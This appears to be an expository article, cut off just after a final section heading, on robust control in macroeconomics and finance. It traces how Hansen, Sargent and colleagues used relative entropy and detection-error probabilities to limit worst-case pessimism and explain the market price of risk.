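# Detection-error probabilities as a limit on pessimism in robust control

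## Worst-case decisions and the charge of over-caution, up to 1999

Robust control is a method for choosing actions when the model may be wrong. The decision maker considers a set of alternatives to the model and picks the action with the best worst-case result across them, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the action that does best if the model is right. Control engineers developed the method from the mid-1970s, and in the 1990s the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent began to apply it to macroeconomics and finance. If the set of alternatives is large enough, it will include one under which almost any venture fails, so critics have charged robust rules with being too cautious. Hansen and Sargent eventually replied by admitting only alternatives that a statistician with limited data could easily confuse with the original model. They measured this confusion by a detection-error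 probability, the average chance that a test picks the wrong one of the two models.

### Risk, and doubt about the model

*Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) describes a model as a probability distribution over a sequence. A model of household income, for example, assigns a probability to every path that income might follow from quarter to quarter. Someone who trusts the model can rank actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as though maximising expected utility under a single personal probability distribution. Savage did not require this distribution to be correct, but the rational-expectations economists who followed John Muth did, and they gave the people inside an economic model the same probabilities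 as the model.

Hansen and Sargent saw an inconsistency in how economists then used such models. Many economists clearly distrusted their own models. They removed seasonal swings from the data because the models handled those swings badly, or tried to match only a few broad facts. Yet they assumed that the consumers and firms inside the models had no doubts. Hansen and Sargent proposed to let these agents share the economist's distrust. Each agent then has a reference model, the single probability model that the agent uses but does not fully trust. The agent worries about misspecification, meaning any difference between the reference model and the process that generates the data.

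This worry differs from ordinary risk. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent reserve "risk" for unknown outcomes with known probabilities. They use "ambiguity" for not knowing how much weight to give each of several probability models, and "misspecification" for not knowing how a model's probabilities might be flawed. Frank Knight had similarly distinguished risk from uncertainty that no probability distribution describes in 1921, but Savage's axioms seemed to make the distinction irrelevant to behaviour.

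In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 balls, red or black. The subject knows that urn A holds fifty of each colour but knows nothing about the mixture in urn B. The subject bets on a colour and an urn, and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn from that urn. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but to prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability fits this pattern, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in urn B, yet their probabilities must sum to one.

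Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in 1989, explained the pattern and gave it an axiomatic basis. The subject knows too little about urn B to settle on one distribution, so they consider a set of distributions, the ambiguity set, and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set runs from 30 black balls to 70, someone neutral towards ordinary risk values either bet on urn B at $30 and a bet on urn A at $50. The maxmin rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

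Two of the axioms contain most of what is new. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant prize never reverses a preference between them, whereas the usual independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two acts never rank a mixture of them below either. This is sensible because a mixture can serve as a hedge. If a fair coin decides whether to bet on red or black from urn B, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler added the standard axioms of ordering, continuity and monotonicity, and proved that a person's preferences satisfy the whole list if and only if the maxmin rule represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts.

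The theorem recovers the set from choices a person already makes, so it doesn't help someone who wants advice on how large the set should be. The range of 30 to 70 black balls was arbitrary. A range of 0 to 100 also satisfies the axioms, but it makes every bet on urn B worthless.

### Relative entropy

An urn has a limited number of possible compositions, but a model of income over several decades can be wrong in too many ways to list. Robust control replaced the list with a single reference model and every model within some distance of it. Hansen and Sargent recount that control theorists adopted this approach after finding that policies designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should have. At the time, economists were adopting the older version of control theory, which assumes that the model is correct.

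The distance is relative entropy. Let m be the likelihood ratio of an alternative model to the reference model, so that m exceeds one for outcomes the alternative makes more likely and falls below one for the others. With E for an expectation under the reference model, E[m] = 1, and the expected utility under the alternative is E[mU]. Relative entropy is then

E[m log m],

which equals the expected log likelihood ratio taken under the alternative. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model is a fair coin and the alternative a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, relative entropy is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.02. A coin with a 90% chance of heads comes out at about 0.37. An alternative that gives positive probability to an event the reference model rules out has infinite relative entropy, so no finite limit lets it in. This already excludes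 some of the wilder fears.

The formula is simple for a normally distributed shock. Let the shock ε have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference model, and let the alternative move its mean by w. The log likelihood ratio at ε is wε − w²/2. Under the alternative ε averages w, so the expected log ratio per period is w² − w²/2 = w²/2. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives 0.02, about the same as the 60% coin.

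In a dynamic model, the mean shift may vary from period to period and depend on the whole history so far. An alternative model can therefore turn shocks that are independent under the reference model into long runs of bad shocks, or change the relation between this quarter's state and the next. Its discrepancy from the reference model is still measured by squared mean shifts.

### A penalty or a limit

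There are two ways to keep the search for a worst case within bounds. One charges for departures from the reference model. For a given action with utility U, the decision maker evaluates

min over m of E[mU] + θE[m log m], with E[m] = 1,

where θ, the penalty parameter, is the price per unit of relative entropy. A high θ makes departures expensive and so expresses confidence in the reference model. A low θ expresses a strong fear of misspecification.

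Hansen and Sargent set out the algebra for doubts about a prior, and the same steps work here. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero, outcome by outcome, gives U + θ + θ log m + λ = 0, where λ is the multiplier that keeps the average of m at one. Hence m is proportional to exp(−U/θ), and the worst-case model is

m* = exp(−U/θ) / E[exp(−U/θ)].

It raises the probability of every bad outcome and lowers that of every good one, exponentially in utility. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Putting m* back into the objective leaves

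−θ log E[exp(−U/θ)],

provided that the expectation is finite. As θ grows without limit the expression tends to plain expected utility. As θ falls towards zero it tends to the utility of the worst outcome the reference model allows.

In the other form, the decision maker minimises E[mU] over all alternatives with E[m log m] ≤ η, where η is the entropy bound. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule with a ball of radius η around the reference model as the ambiguity set. Economists call the first form "multiplier preferences" and the second "constraint preferences".

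Lagrange's method connects the limited problem to the penalty problem. It attaches a multiplier θ to the constraint and minimises E[mU] + θ(E[m log m] − η), which is the penalty problem apart from the constant −θη. So for each η that binds, there is a θ that yields the same worst-case model, and θ measures how fast the worst-case value falls as the bound loosens. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use the same connection in a model with many periods. Their limit applies to a discounted sum of squared mean shifts, averaged over states, so a worst case may contain large shifts in some periods and small ones in others.

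If a payoff, measured in utility, is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, then lowering the mean reduces the expected payoff the most for a given relative entropy. A bound of η on relative entropy permits a shift of w = √(2η) standard deviations, so the worst-case expected payoff is 1 − 2√(2η). The penalty form gives the same worst-case model when the penalty parameter is θ = 2/w, and its value is 1 − 2/θ.

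| Entropy bound η | Mean shift w | Matching θ | Worst-case expected payoff | Value in the penalty form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The two value columns differ by θη, the entropy penalty. At η = 0.125 and θ = 4, both forms have the same worst-case model, but the payoff's value is 0 in the constraint form and 0.5 in the penalty form. The penalty-form value is always halfway between the reference mean and the worst-case mean. A person choosing between this payoff and a sure one may therefore choose differently depending on which form they use.

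Because the loss grows with the square root of the bound, quadrupling the bound only doubles the loss, but the loss rises fastest when the bound is small. A bound of 0.005, which permits a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, already lowers the value by 0.2.

### Caution without a measure

If the alternative to this payoff is receiving zero for certain, a decision maker using the constraint form should accept the payoff at η = 0.02, is indifferent at η = 0.125, and should refuse it at η = 0.5, even though the payoff and the reference model are the same in all three cases. In general, the decision maker should refuse a normal payoff with positive mean μ and standard deviation s in favor of a certain zero once η exceeds μ²/(2s²). This threshold is always finite, so a large enough η leads to refusal of any such payoff, however attractive.

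The charge of over-caution is that the advice depends on a number, η, that the theory gives no way to choose. A timid adviser can pick a large η and reject anything risky. An economist who wants to explain why investors or central banks behave cautiously can usually find an η that fits. (Christopher Sims and Lars Svensson, both macroeconomists, later raised objections to robust control that go beyond the choice of this number.) Hansen and Sargent acknowledged the gap in 2001, when they called θ the "single free parameter" that their approach adds to rational expectations.

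No single θ is sensible for every problem, also because θ is measured in units of utility. If the payoff above is restated in cents instead of dollars, its standard deviation becomes 200, and with θ still at 4 the worst-case mean shift rises from half a standard deviation to fifty. Hansen and Sargent therefore describe θ as specific to its context and say it should depend on how much confidence the historical data behind a model inspire.

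Part of the charge rests on a misreading, because a robust decision maker need not believe the worst-case model. Hansen and colleagues stress that the decision maker's model remains the reference model, and that the worst case is a by-product of planning for many models at once. Such planning guarantees a minimum expected payoff. In the example, choosing θ = 4 ensures an expected payoff of at least 0.5 − 4e under any alternative with relative entropy e. Choosing θ = 10 guarantees 0.8 − 10e, which is better if the reference model is nearly right but worse once e exceeds 0.05. A lower θ therefore makes the guaranteed payoff start lower but fall more slowly as e increases.

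Caution in this sense can also call for stronger action. Using Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy, Hansen and Sargent found that a central bank that doubts the model should move interest rates more aggressively. Slow, persistent deviations of output and inflation do the most harm in that model, and a strong response shortens them. The robust rules performed worse than the ordinary optimal rule when Ball's model was correct, but better once the process generating the data had moved far enough towards the worst case.

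These points reasonably defend wanting some robustness, but they do not settle how much. Guarding against models that nobody has reason to fear does more harm than good, because a central bank that reacts too strongly to an imaginary defect in its model sets worse policy in every quarter in which the defect does not appear.

### How much fear asset prices require

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) open *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* with Descartes's supposition that a powerful and malignant being is devoted to deceiving him. The deceiver in their own model is an imaginary opponent, used as a computational device, who chooses the mean shifts, and θ limits his choice. They asked what value of θ the prices of financial assets would imply, rather than arguing for one.

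The setting is the permanent-income model, in which a consumer saves and borrows to keep consumption smooth while income fluctuates. Utility depends on the squared distance of consumption services from an ideal level, and past consumption creates habits that raise the consumption needed for a given level of services. Income has a persistent component and a transitory one. In the standard version, where the consumer trusts the model and the interest rate just offsets impatience, consumption responds only to news and there is no precautionary saving. A consumer who fears that the model is misspecified does save as a precaution. Saving and borrowing can absorb brief disturbances, so the damaging errors are those that keep income below expectations for a long time, and the consumer builds up wealth to guard against them.

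Consumption and investment data alone cannot reveal this saving. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture that reconstructs the 1999 model, states the result as a proposition. If only θ and the discount factor, which measures patience, can vary, one can offset any increase in fear by making the consumer less patient, within a range that runs from complete trust down to some minimum θ. Fear encourages saving and impatience discourages it, and along a particular curve of paired values the effects cancel exactly. Consumption and investment then follow the same path at every point on the curve, so these data cannot distinguish a frightened, impatient consumer from a confident, patient one.

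Nobody can therefore estimate θ from those records alone. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini took advantage of this. They first fitted the model without any fear of misspecification to quarterly United States data on consumption and investment from 1970 to the third quarter of 1996, fixing the discount factor at 0.9971, which corresponds to a real interest rate of 2.5% a year. They estimated the larger root of the persistent income component at 0.998, which makes shocks to that component almost indistinguishable from permanent ones. They then traced the curve of pairs of θ and the discount factor that fit the quantities equally well, and used asset prices to choose among them.

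The relevant price is the market price of risk, the highest expected return above the safe rate, per unit of standard deviation, that investors can obtain. In asset-pricing theory, it equals the standard deviation of the stochastic discount factor divided by that factor's mean. The stochastic discount factor is the random variable that converts a future payoff into a price today. In ordinary models, it varies only with the marginal utility of consumption. Aggregate consumption is so smooth that these models imply a market price of risk far too low to match the returns on shares, which is one form of the equity premium puzzle.

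Doubt about the model adds a second source of variation to the discount factor. A consumer who guards against the worst case uses worst-case probabilities to value an extra dollar in each future state, so the discount factor is multiplied by the likelihood ratio m* derived above. If the worst case shifts the mean of a shock by w standard deviations, m* has a mean of one and a standard deviation of √(exp(w²) − 1), which is very nearly w when w is small. In QuantEcon's simulation of two million draws, a shift of 0.10 gave a standard deviation of 0.1003, and a shift of 0.20 gave 0.2022. Fear that the mean of a shock is off by a tenth of a standard deviation therefore adds about 0.10 to the market price of risk.

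Given that near-equality, a market price of risk of 0.2 a quarter implies a worst-case shift of about 0.2 standard deviations a quarter, if the ordinary part of the discount factor contributes almost nothing. A modest-looking error in the mean can therefore produce what an observer would otherwise take for extreme risk aversion, without changing the model's account of consumption and investment.

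The same decision rules can also be interpreted as extra aversion to risk. The expression −θ log E[exp(−U/θ)] had appeared earlier in control theory and in work on preferences with that interpretation and no mention of misspecification, and behaviour in this model is the same under both interpretations. The choice between them matters for the charge of over-caution because extra risk aversion is a taste, which needs no justification, while fear of misspecification is a judgement about which models might be true, and one can ask whether it is reasonable.

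The 1999 exercise did little to answer that question. A value of θ inferred from asset prices cannot also serve as evidence that doubt about the model explains those prices, since some other value would have fitted a much higher market price of risk nearly as well. Hansen and colleagues later described the 1999 result as holding for "empirically plausible" amounts of model uncertainty, and defined plausibility by the probability of mistaking one model for another. Hansen and Sargent had already used that probability in 2001 to restrict the choice of θ. Without it, readers can judge only by impression whether 0.2 standard deviations a quarter is a small doubt or a large one.

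## Detection-error probabilities enter the theory, 2002–2003

Whether 0.2 standard deviations a quarter is a small doubt or a large one depends on how much data the decision maker has. Suppose, for example, that the reference model is a fair coin and the worst-case model is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a difference with about the same relative entropy as a mean shift of 0.2. A statistician sees 20 flips and has to say which coin produced them. The sensible rule is to name the coin that makes the observed flips more likely, which here means naming the biased coin after 12 or more heads. A fair coin produces 12 or more heads about 25% of the time, and the biased coin produces 11 or fewer about 40% of the time. The average error rate is therefore about 0.33, so it is reasonable to guard against the biased coin. After 200 flips the average error rate is about 0.08, and the same precaution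 is harder to defend.

This average is the detection-error probability. Hansen and colleagues used it in 2002 to choose θ in a version of the permanent-income model. They took the idea from an early draft by Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent. The finished paper, *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (2003), supplied the theory behind the method and showed how much of the reward for holding risky assets doubt could explain under this method.

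### Choosing θ by simulation

Let model A be the reference model and model B the worst-case model for some θ. A likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the observed data under each model and picks the model under which the data are more probable. Let p_A be the chance that the test picks B when A generated the data, and p_B the chance that it picks A when B did. The detection-error probability is

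p = ½(p_A + p_B).

When θ is infinite, the two models are identical and p is 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. As θ falls, the worst-case model moves away from the reference model and p drops towards zero.

The calibration runs as follows.

1. Fix a value of θ, and solve the decision problem for the robust decision rule and the worst-case model.
2. Simulate a history of T observations from the reference model, where T is the length of the actual data record. The decision maker follows the robust rule throughout.
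3. Compute the likelihood of this history under both models, and count an error if the worst-case model has the higher one. Repeat this for many histories. The share of errors estimates p_A.
4. Simulate histories from the worst-case model, with the decision maker following the same rule, and count an error whenever the reference model has the higher likelihood. The share of errors estimates p_B.
5. Average the two shares. If p is below the chosen level, the worst-case model is too easy to detect, so raise θ and start again. If p is above that level, lower θ.

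Hansen and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each setting, each about 107 quarters long, the length of the record to which the 1999 model had been fitted. One comparison shows that θ means little by itself. They held θ at about 13,300 and varied the ideal level of consumption services, which governs how sharply the consumer's utility curves. The value of p was 0.384 at an ideal level of 24, 0.322 at 30 and 0.258 at 36. With the same θ, the consumer therefore feared errors that were nearly undetectable at an ideal level of 24 but noticeably easier to detect at 36.

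### A formula for normal shocks

When shocks are normal and the worst case shifts their mean by a constant amount, nobody needs to simulate anything. Let the shocks ε be independent with standard deviation one, and let their mean be zero under A and w under B. Each observation adds wε − w²/2 to the log likelihood ratio of B to A, so after T observations the ratio is

ℓ = w(ε₁ + … + ε_T) − Tw²/2.

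If A generates the data, the sum of the shocks has mean zero and variance T. Then ℓ is normal with mean −Tw²/2 and standard deviation |w|√T. The test errs when ℓ is positive, which requires ℓ to exceed its mean by Tw²/2, or |w|√T/2 standard deviations. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the chance of this is Φ(−|w|√T/2). If B generates the data, ℓ has mean +Tw²/2 and the same standard deviation, and the test errs when ℓ is negative, which has the same probability. So

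p = Φ(−|w|√T/2).

Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, proved versions of this formula for several standard consumption models and credited Edouard Djeutem with the first version, in 2014. Okubo notes that economists had been simulating 100,000 or 500,000 histories for each of the two error rates, and had to repeat the simulations for every θ they tried.

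The formula is also a reasonable approximation when the shift is not quite constant. At an ideal level of 36, Hansen and colleagues found a median shift of about 0.119 standard deviations. With T = 107, the formula gives p = 0.27, close to their simulated 0.258.

The shift w and the record length T affect p only through the product |w|√T, so quadrupling the length of the record has the same effect as doubling the shift. Measuring time in years instead of quarters doesn't change p, because the mean of a variable's growth is proportional to the length of the period while its standard deviation is proportional to the square root. A shift of 0.2 a quarter becomes 0.4 a year, 200 quarters become 50 years, and |w|√T stays at 2.8.

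Solving for the shift gives

|w| = −2Φ⁻¹(p)/√T,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. This converts a tolerable error rate and a length of record into a limit on fear. If the decision maker sets p at 0.1, a record of 200 observations permits a shift of 0.18 standard deviations.

A decision maker again chooses between a normal payoff with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 and a certain payoff of zero. If they value the normal payoff by its worst-case mean, they refuse it once the permitted shift exceeds 0.5 standard deviations. Once p is fixed, the decision is determined by how many independent payoffs of the same kind they have seen. With p at 0.1, the worst-case mean after 200 payoffs is 0.64, so they accept. After 25 payoffs, the permitted shift is 0.51 standard deviations and the worst-case mean is slightly negative, so they refuse. They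 need at least 27 payoffs to accept.

The procedure also keeps the worst-case shift from depending on the payoff's units. Restating the payoff in cents instead of dollars, with p held fixed, multiplies θ by 100 and leaves the shift unchanged.

### How fast the errors disappear

In many models the worst-case shift varies with the state of the economy, and the log likelihood ratio no longer has a normal distribution. Anderson and colleagues therefore worked with an upper limit on p that Herman Chernoff had proposed in 1952. Its derivation begins by writing both error rates as expectations under model A. The chance of wrongly picking B is the expectation of a variable that equals one when ℓ is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio exp(ℓ) converts a probability under B into an expectation under A, so the chance of wrongly picking A is the expectation of a variable that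 equals exp(ℓ) when ℓ is negative and zero otherwise. The sum of the two variables is exp(ℓ) or 1, whichever is smaller. Hence

p = ½E[min(exp(ℓ), 1)].

The minimum has a kink, which makes the expectation awkward to compute. Chernoff replaced it with a smooth curve. For any positive number s and any α between zero and one,

min(s, 1) ≤ s^α.

If s is below one, raising it to a power below one makes it larger. If s is above one, s^α is also above one. The two sides agree at s = 1. Putting exp(ℓ) in place of s gives

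p ≤ ½E[exp(αℓ)].

For normal shocks with a constant shift, the expectation is a product of T identical factors. Each factor is E[exp(αwε − αw²/2)]. Since E[exp(kε)] = exp(k²/2) for a standard normal ε, the factor equals exp(α²w²/2 − αw²/2), or exp(−α(1 − α)w²/2). The bound is lowest when α(1 − α) is largest, at α = ½, and then

p ≤ ½exp(−Tw²/8).

The quantity w²/8 is the Chernoff rate, the speed at which the bound falls as data accumulate. The time the bound takes to halve is ln 2 divided by this rate, so doubling the shift divides that time by four. At a shift of 0.1, the rate is 0.00125 a quarter and the half-life is about 554 quarters, or nearly 140 years. The half-life is 139 quarters at a shift of 0.2 and 35 quarters, less than nine years, at 0.4.

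The bound is loose, but it describes the pace of learning well because the true p eventually falls at the same exponential rate. For large x, Φ(−x) is close to exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). When x = |w|√T/2, the exponential term is exp(−Tw²/8), as in the bound.

The Chernoff rate is exactly a quarter of the relative entropy per period, w²/2, so a limit on entropy implies a limit on detectability, at least for normal shocks. Relative entropy gives the rate at which the probability of one kind of error falls when the statistician holds the other fixed, as in a significance test that protects a favoured hypothesis. The Chernoff rate applies when the statistician treats the models evenly and both error probabilities fall together. Anderson and colleagues gave each model a prior probability of one half, so the worst-case model does not have to overcome a presumption in favour of the reference model.

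If the shift depends on the state, the rate does too. The bound becomes

p ≤ ½E*[exp(−∫w(x_t)²/8 dt)],

with the integral running over the length of the record and E* an expectation under a model halfway between the two in its mean shift. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the formula for the price of a bond that pays one unit at the end of the record, with the Chernoff rate in the place of the interest rate. Economists already had methods for computing such prices, and Anderson and colleagues could borrow them.

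### Results for fifty years of data

Anderson and colleagues set T = 200 periods, which is fifty years if each period is a quarter. They calculated the bound and the actual detection-error probability, first for a constant worst-case shift and then for a continuous-time version of the 1999 permanent-income model, in which the shift varies. The table gives some of their results.

| Shift w | Constant shift: bound | Constant shift: p | Permanent income: bound | Permanent income: p |
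|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.479 | 0.388 |
| 0.10 | 0.389 | 0.240 | 0.372 | 0.231 |
| 0.14 | 0.306 | 0.161 | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.184 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 0.054 |
| 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.000 |

(The paper also prints a Chernoff rate of 0.0015 for a constant shift of 0.14. This is a misprint for about 0.0025, and the bound next to it is correct.)

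With fifty years of quarterly data, a statistician would choose the wrong model almost a quarter of the time if the shift were 0.1, and about twice in a thousand attempts if it were 0.4. Anderson and colleagues concluded that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and that shifts of 0.4 are easy to detect. For the shift of 0.2 that had earlier been difficult to judge, the error probability is 0.079. The formula for a constant shift gives 0.15 on the shorter record of 107 quarters that Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini used in 1999. A shift of 0.2 is therefore a moderately large doubt with fifty years of data, and is easier to defend with about half as much.

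In the permanent-income model, the worst-case model mainly distorts the persistent component of income, because saving already absorbs brief losses. The marginal utility of consumption has no tendency to rise or fall under the reference model, but under the worst-case model any departure from zero tends to grow over time, and a lower θ makes it grow faster.

The permanent-income probabilities come from 1,000 simulated histories, so the one at a shift of 0.1 has a sampling error of about one percentage point. The difference between that probability, 0.231, and the constant-shift result, 0.240, is within this error. At a shift of 0.2, the difference between 0.054 in the permanent-income model and 0.079 with a constant shift is too large to be sampling error. A likely reason is that the worst-case shift in the permanent-income model is proportional to the marginal utility of consumption. If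 marginal utility grows under the worst case, the shift grows with it and becomes easier to detect. Anderson and colleagues report that the shift fluctuates little relative to its average size, which helps to explain why the two models agree so well when the shift is small.

### Why the fear is about means

Every alternative so far has changed the mean of a shock but not its standard deviation. Robust decision makers could in principle worry about volatility too, but Anderson and colleagues argue for leaving it out because decision makers can learn volatility from data much faster than they can learn means.

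If an economic variable is recorded for fifty years, its average growth per quarter is its total change divided by 200. The total change depends only on the first and last values, so recording the variable daily instead of quarterly does not improve the estimate. The standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07 quarterly standard deviations, and only a longer record would reduce it. More frequent readings do improve estimates of volatility, because each one shows how much the variable moved in a short interval. A statistician can estimate the standard deviation to within about 5% from 200 quarterly changes, and to within about 0.6% from 12,600 daily changes over the same fifty years.

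In the continuous-time limit, where readings are infinitely frequent, the volatility can be calculated exactly from a record of any positive length. An alternative model with a different volatility then assigns probability one to paths that have probability zero under the reference model. Its relative entropy is therefore infinite, and it cannot be the worst case for any finite θ. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion is weaker for actual data, which are not continuous; national consumption, for example, is not observed every day. But they argue that conditional means are still much harder to estimate than conditional variances, and that a theory of plausible doubt should therefore concentrate on the means.

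Some errors in the mean are also easy to detect. If part of the economy evolves without noise, as a capital stock does when it simply adds up past investment, then a model that changes that part's law of motion can be rejected at the first observation. A mean shift can be hard to detect only in the parts of the economy that random shocks affect.

Jumps give a cautious decision maker something else to fear. A model can include sudden, infrequent changes of state, such as a crash, as well as small continual shocks. If V(x) is the value of being in state x, the worst-case model multiplies the frequency of a jump from x to y by

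exp[(V(x) − V(y))/θ],

so jumps to worse states become more frequent and jumps to better ones become rarer. This is the same exponential tilting as before, applied to jumps. For these distortions, Anderson and colleagues used a version of the Chernoff bound that C. M. Newman and B. W. Stuck had worked out in the 1970s, in which α = ½ no longer necessarily gives the lowest bound. They expected robustness to matter most in economies with large, rare shocks. All three of their numerical examples nevertheless leave jumps out, so their results do not show how much fear of a crash fifty years of data would permit.

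### The market price of model uncertainty

A worst-case shift of w adds almost exactly |w| to the market price of risk when the shift is small, and in continuous time the relation is exact. Anderson and colleagues call this addition the market price of model uncertainty. (Hansen and colleagues had called it the market price of Knightian uncertainty.)

Hansen and colleagues had calculated p for three models and plotted this price against it. The models gave nearly the same downward-sloping curve if the price was measured over a long enough horizon. Knowing p was therefore almost enough to know the price, even though the models differed in what consumers could observe and in how θ affected their fears.

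The 2003 paper explains the pattern. Suppose that the state x has drift μ(x), its expected change per unit of time, and volatility Λ(x). At each moment, the worst-case model minimises the sum of the entropy penalty, θw²/2, and the effect of the shift on future value, wΛV′(x). Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = −ΛV′(x)/θ.

The shift w gives the worst-case model a drift of μ + Λw. It also enters the formula for asset prices, which uses a drift of μ + Λ(g + w), where g is the ordinary reward for risk, and the bound on p, which uses a drift of μ + ½Λw and a Chernoff rate of w²/8. The market price of model uncertainty and the difficulty of detecting the worst case therefore both depend on the size of w. Preferences and technology affect w, but once w is constant and known, p depends only on w and the length of the record.

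The connection between θ and p is much less stable because it depends on both Λ and V′. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two economies, only one of which has a small but very persistent component in consumption growth. The same θ produces a larger worst-case shift in that economy, because a bad shock lowers consumption for years, and the larger shift is easier to detect.

This gives economists a practical way to tell fear of misspecification from extra risk aversion, which produces the same behaviour in any one economy. Economists who interpret 1/θ as a degree of risk aversion should hold it fixed across economies, since tastes have no reason to change with the process that generates income. If they interpret it as fear of misspecification, they should hold the detection-error probability p fixed and let θ vary.

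Hansen and colleagues learned how much this matters when they changed what the consumer in the 1999 model could see. In the new version, the consumer sees only total income and has to estimate its persistent and transitory parts, which the consumer in the original model observes separately. They had expected the extra confusion to raise the market price of model uncertainty and so help explain why shares return so much more than safe assets.

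With θ at about 13,300 and an ideal consumption level of 36, the price over a four-quarter horizon rose from 0.24 to 0.39 when the consumer also feared errors in the estimates of the hidden parts. But this added fear made the worst-case model easier to detect, so the detection-error probability p fell from 0.258 to 0.148. Raising θ to 20,000 brought p back to 0.247 and lowered the price to 0.25. Almost all of the increase had therefore come from letting the consumer fear a less plausible model.

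The two versions agree less closely over short horizons. With p at about 0.25 in both, the one-quarter price was 0.08 when the consumer had to estimate the parts of income and 0.12 when the consumer could see them. Fear of mistaken estimates takes more than one quarter to affect prices, although it makes the worst-case model easier to detect over the whole record. The common curve is therefore an approximation for models of this kind, and it applies best when one shift accounts for nearly all of both the pricing and the detection.

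Hansen and colleagues also doubted whether they had measured p fairly. Their test compares the reference model with a single alternative, even when the consumer worries about a more complicated family of errors. A statistician choosing among many alternatives would find errors harder to detect, so a fair comparison might allow the consumer who estimates income to be more fearful, and raise the price after all. They only suspected this and did not calculate the adjustment.

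For actual markets, Anderson and colleagues put the market price of risk at about 0.25 a quarter. Attributing all of it to doubt would require a shift of 0.25, for which the formula gives p = 0.04 over 200 quarters. Attributing half of it to doubt would require a shift of 0.125, which raises p to 0.19. They concluded that hard-to-detect errors could account for up to about half of the market price of risk. Something else, such as trading costs or a different model of preferences, has to explain the rest.

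### Rational expectations with finite data

Anderson and colleagues point out that the usual defence of rational expectations, that people eventually correct mistaken beliefs about the process generating the data, assumes an infinite number of observations. The economists who build the models have only a few decades of data, and statistical tests regularly leave them unable to choose among competing specifications. There is no obvious reason why the consumers and investors inside the models should know more.

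They therefore proposed a version of the same principle for finite records. Under calibration by detection-error probability, a decision maker discards the models that can be rejected with the available data, rather than all those that could be rejected with infinite data, and still guards against the rest. At p = 0.1, this permits a mean shift of 0.36 standard deviations after 50 quarters, 0.18 after 200 and 0.09 after 800. Rational expectations is the special case in which the record length T is infinite, where the permitted shift is zero and the decision maker trusts the reference model completely.

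This is a substantial reply to the charge of over-caution. An adviser who accepts p = 0.1 and has 200 observations can no longer justify refusing whatever risk they like by choosing a large enough entropy bound. They have to accept any normally distributed payoff whose mean is more than 0.18 of its standard deviation when the alternative is a certain zero. An economist who wants to explain observed caution faces the same restriction. To attribute a market price of risk of 1 a quarter to doubt, they would need a shift of 1, and a statistician with 200 quarters of data would confuse the two models less than once in a trillion attempts. The calibration shows that a θ low enough to produce such a shift is absurd, which could not be judged from the value of θ alone.

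The calibration also improves on the defence that a robust decision maker need not believe the worst-case model. Critics can answer that such a person still acts as though they believed it, and Anderson and colleagues accept the equivalence. In their model, a planner who had no doubts and held the worst-case beliefs about the forces outside their control would choose the same consumption and investment. If the reference model is true, that planner is wrong, and enough data ought to change their mind. A high p means that the available data are not enough, so an economist with the same record would have trouble showing that the planner's pessimistic beliefs are false.

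Neither paper derives a correct value of p. Hansen and colleagues proposed setting it to "a reasonable number" and working back to θ, which replaces a judgement about θ with one about p. This helps because people can form an opinion about p without knowing the model. An error rate of 0.2 after fifty years of data means the same thing in a model of saving as in a model of share prices, whereas θ = 13,300 can't be interpreted without knowing the utility function and its units. Anderson and colleagues compare using a hypothetical test between two models to judge doubt with the way economists judge risk aversion. Few people can say whether a risk-aversion coefficient of 50 is high, but they can say whether they would turn down a particular gamble, so economists ask which gambles the coefficient would lead someone to refuse.

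The test is deliberately simpler than real statistical work. The statistician compares only two models, gives them equal prior probability, treats the two possible errors as equally serious, and must decide when the record ends. Anderson and colleagues note that versions of Chernoff's bound exist for more than two models and for statisticians who can wait for more data. Their own decision maker does not use new data to improve the reference model because, they argue, someone who discounts the future would have to wait too long for an answer. This is plausible at a shift of 0.1, where even the bound on the error rate takes nearly 140 years to halve. At 0.4 the half-life is under nine years, but the calibration would usually have already excluded a shift that large.

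## Risk premia explained by doubt about consumption growth, 2000–2009

In 2003, Anderson and colleagues could attribute about half of the market price of risk to errors that would be hard to detect in fifty years of data. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) attributed most of it to such errors. The consumer in their model is only mildly averse to risk but distrusts the estimated growth rate of consumption. Their paper was a response to Robert Lucas, who had dismissed a rival explanation in which the consumer trusts the model and is extremely averse to risk.

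### Tallarini's fit and Lucas's objection

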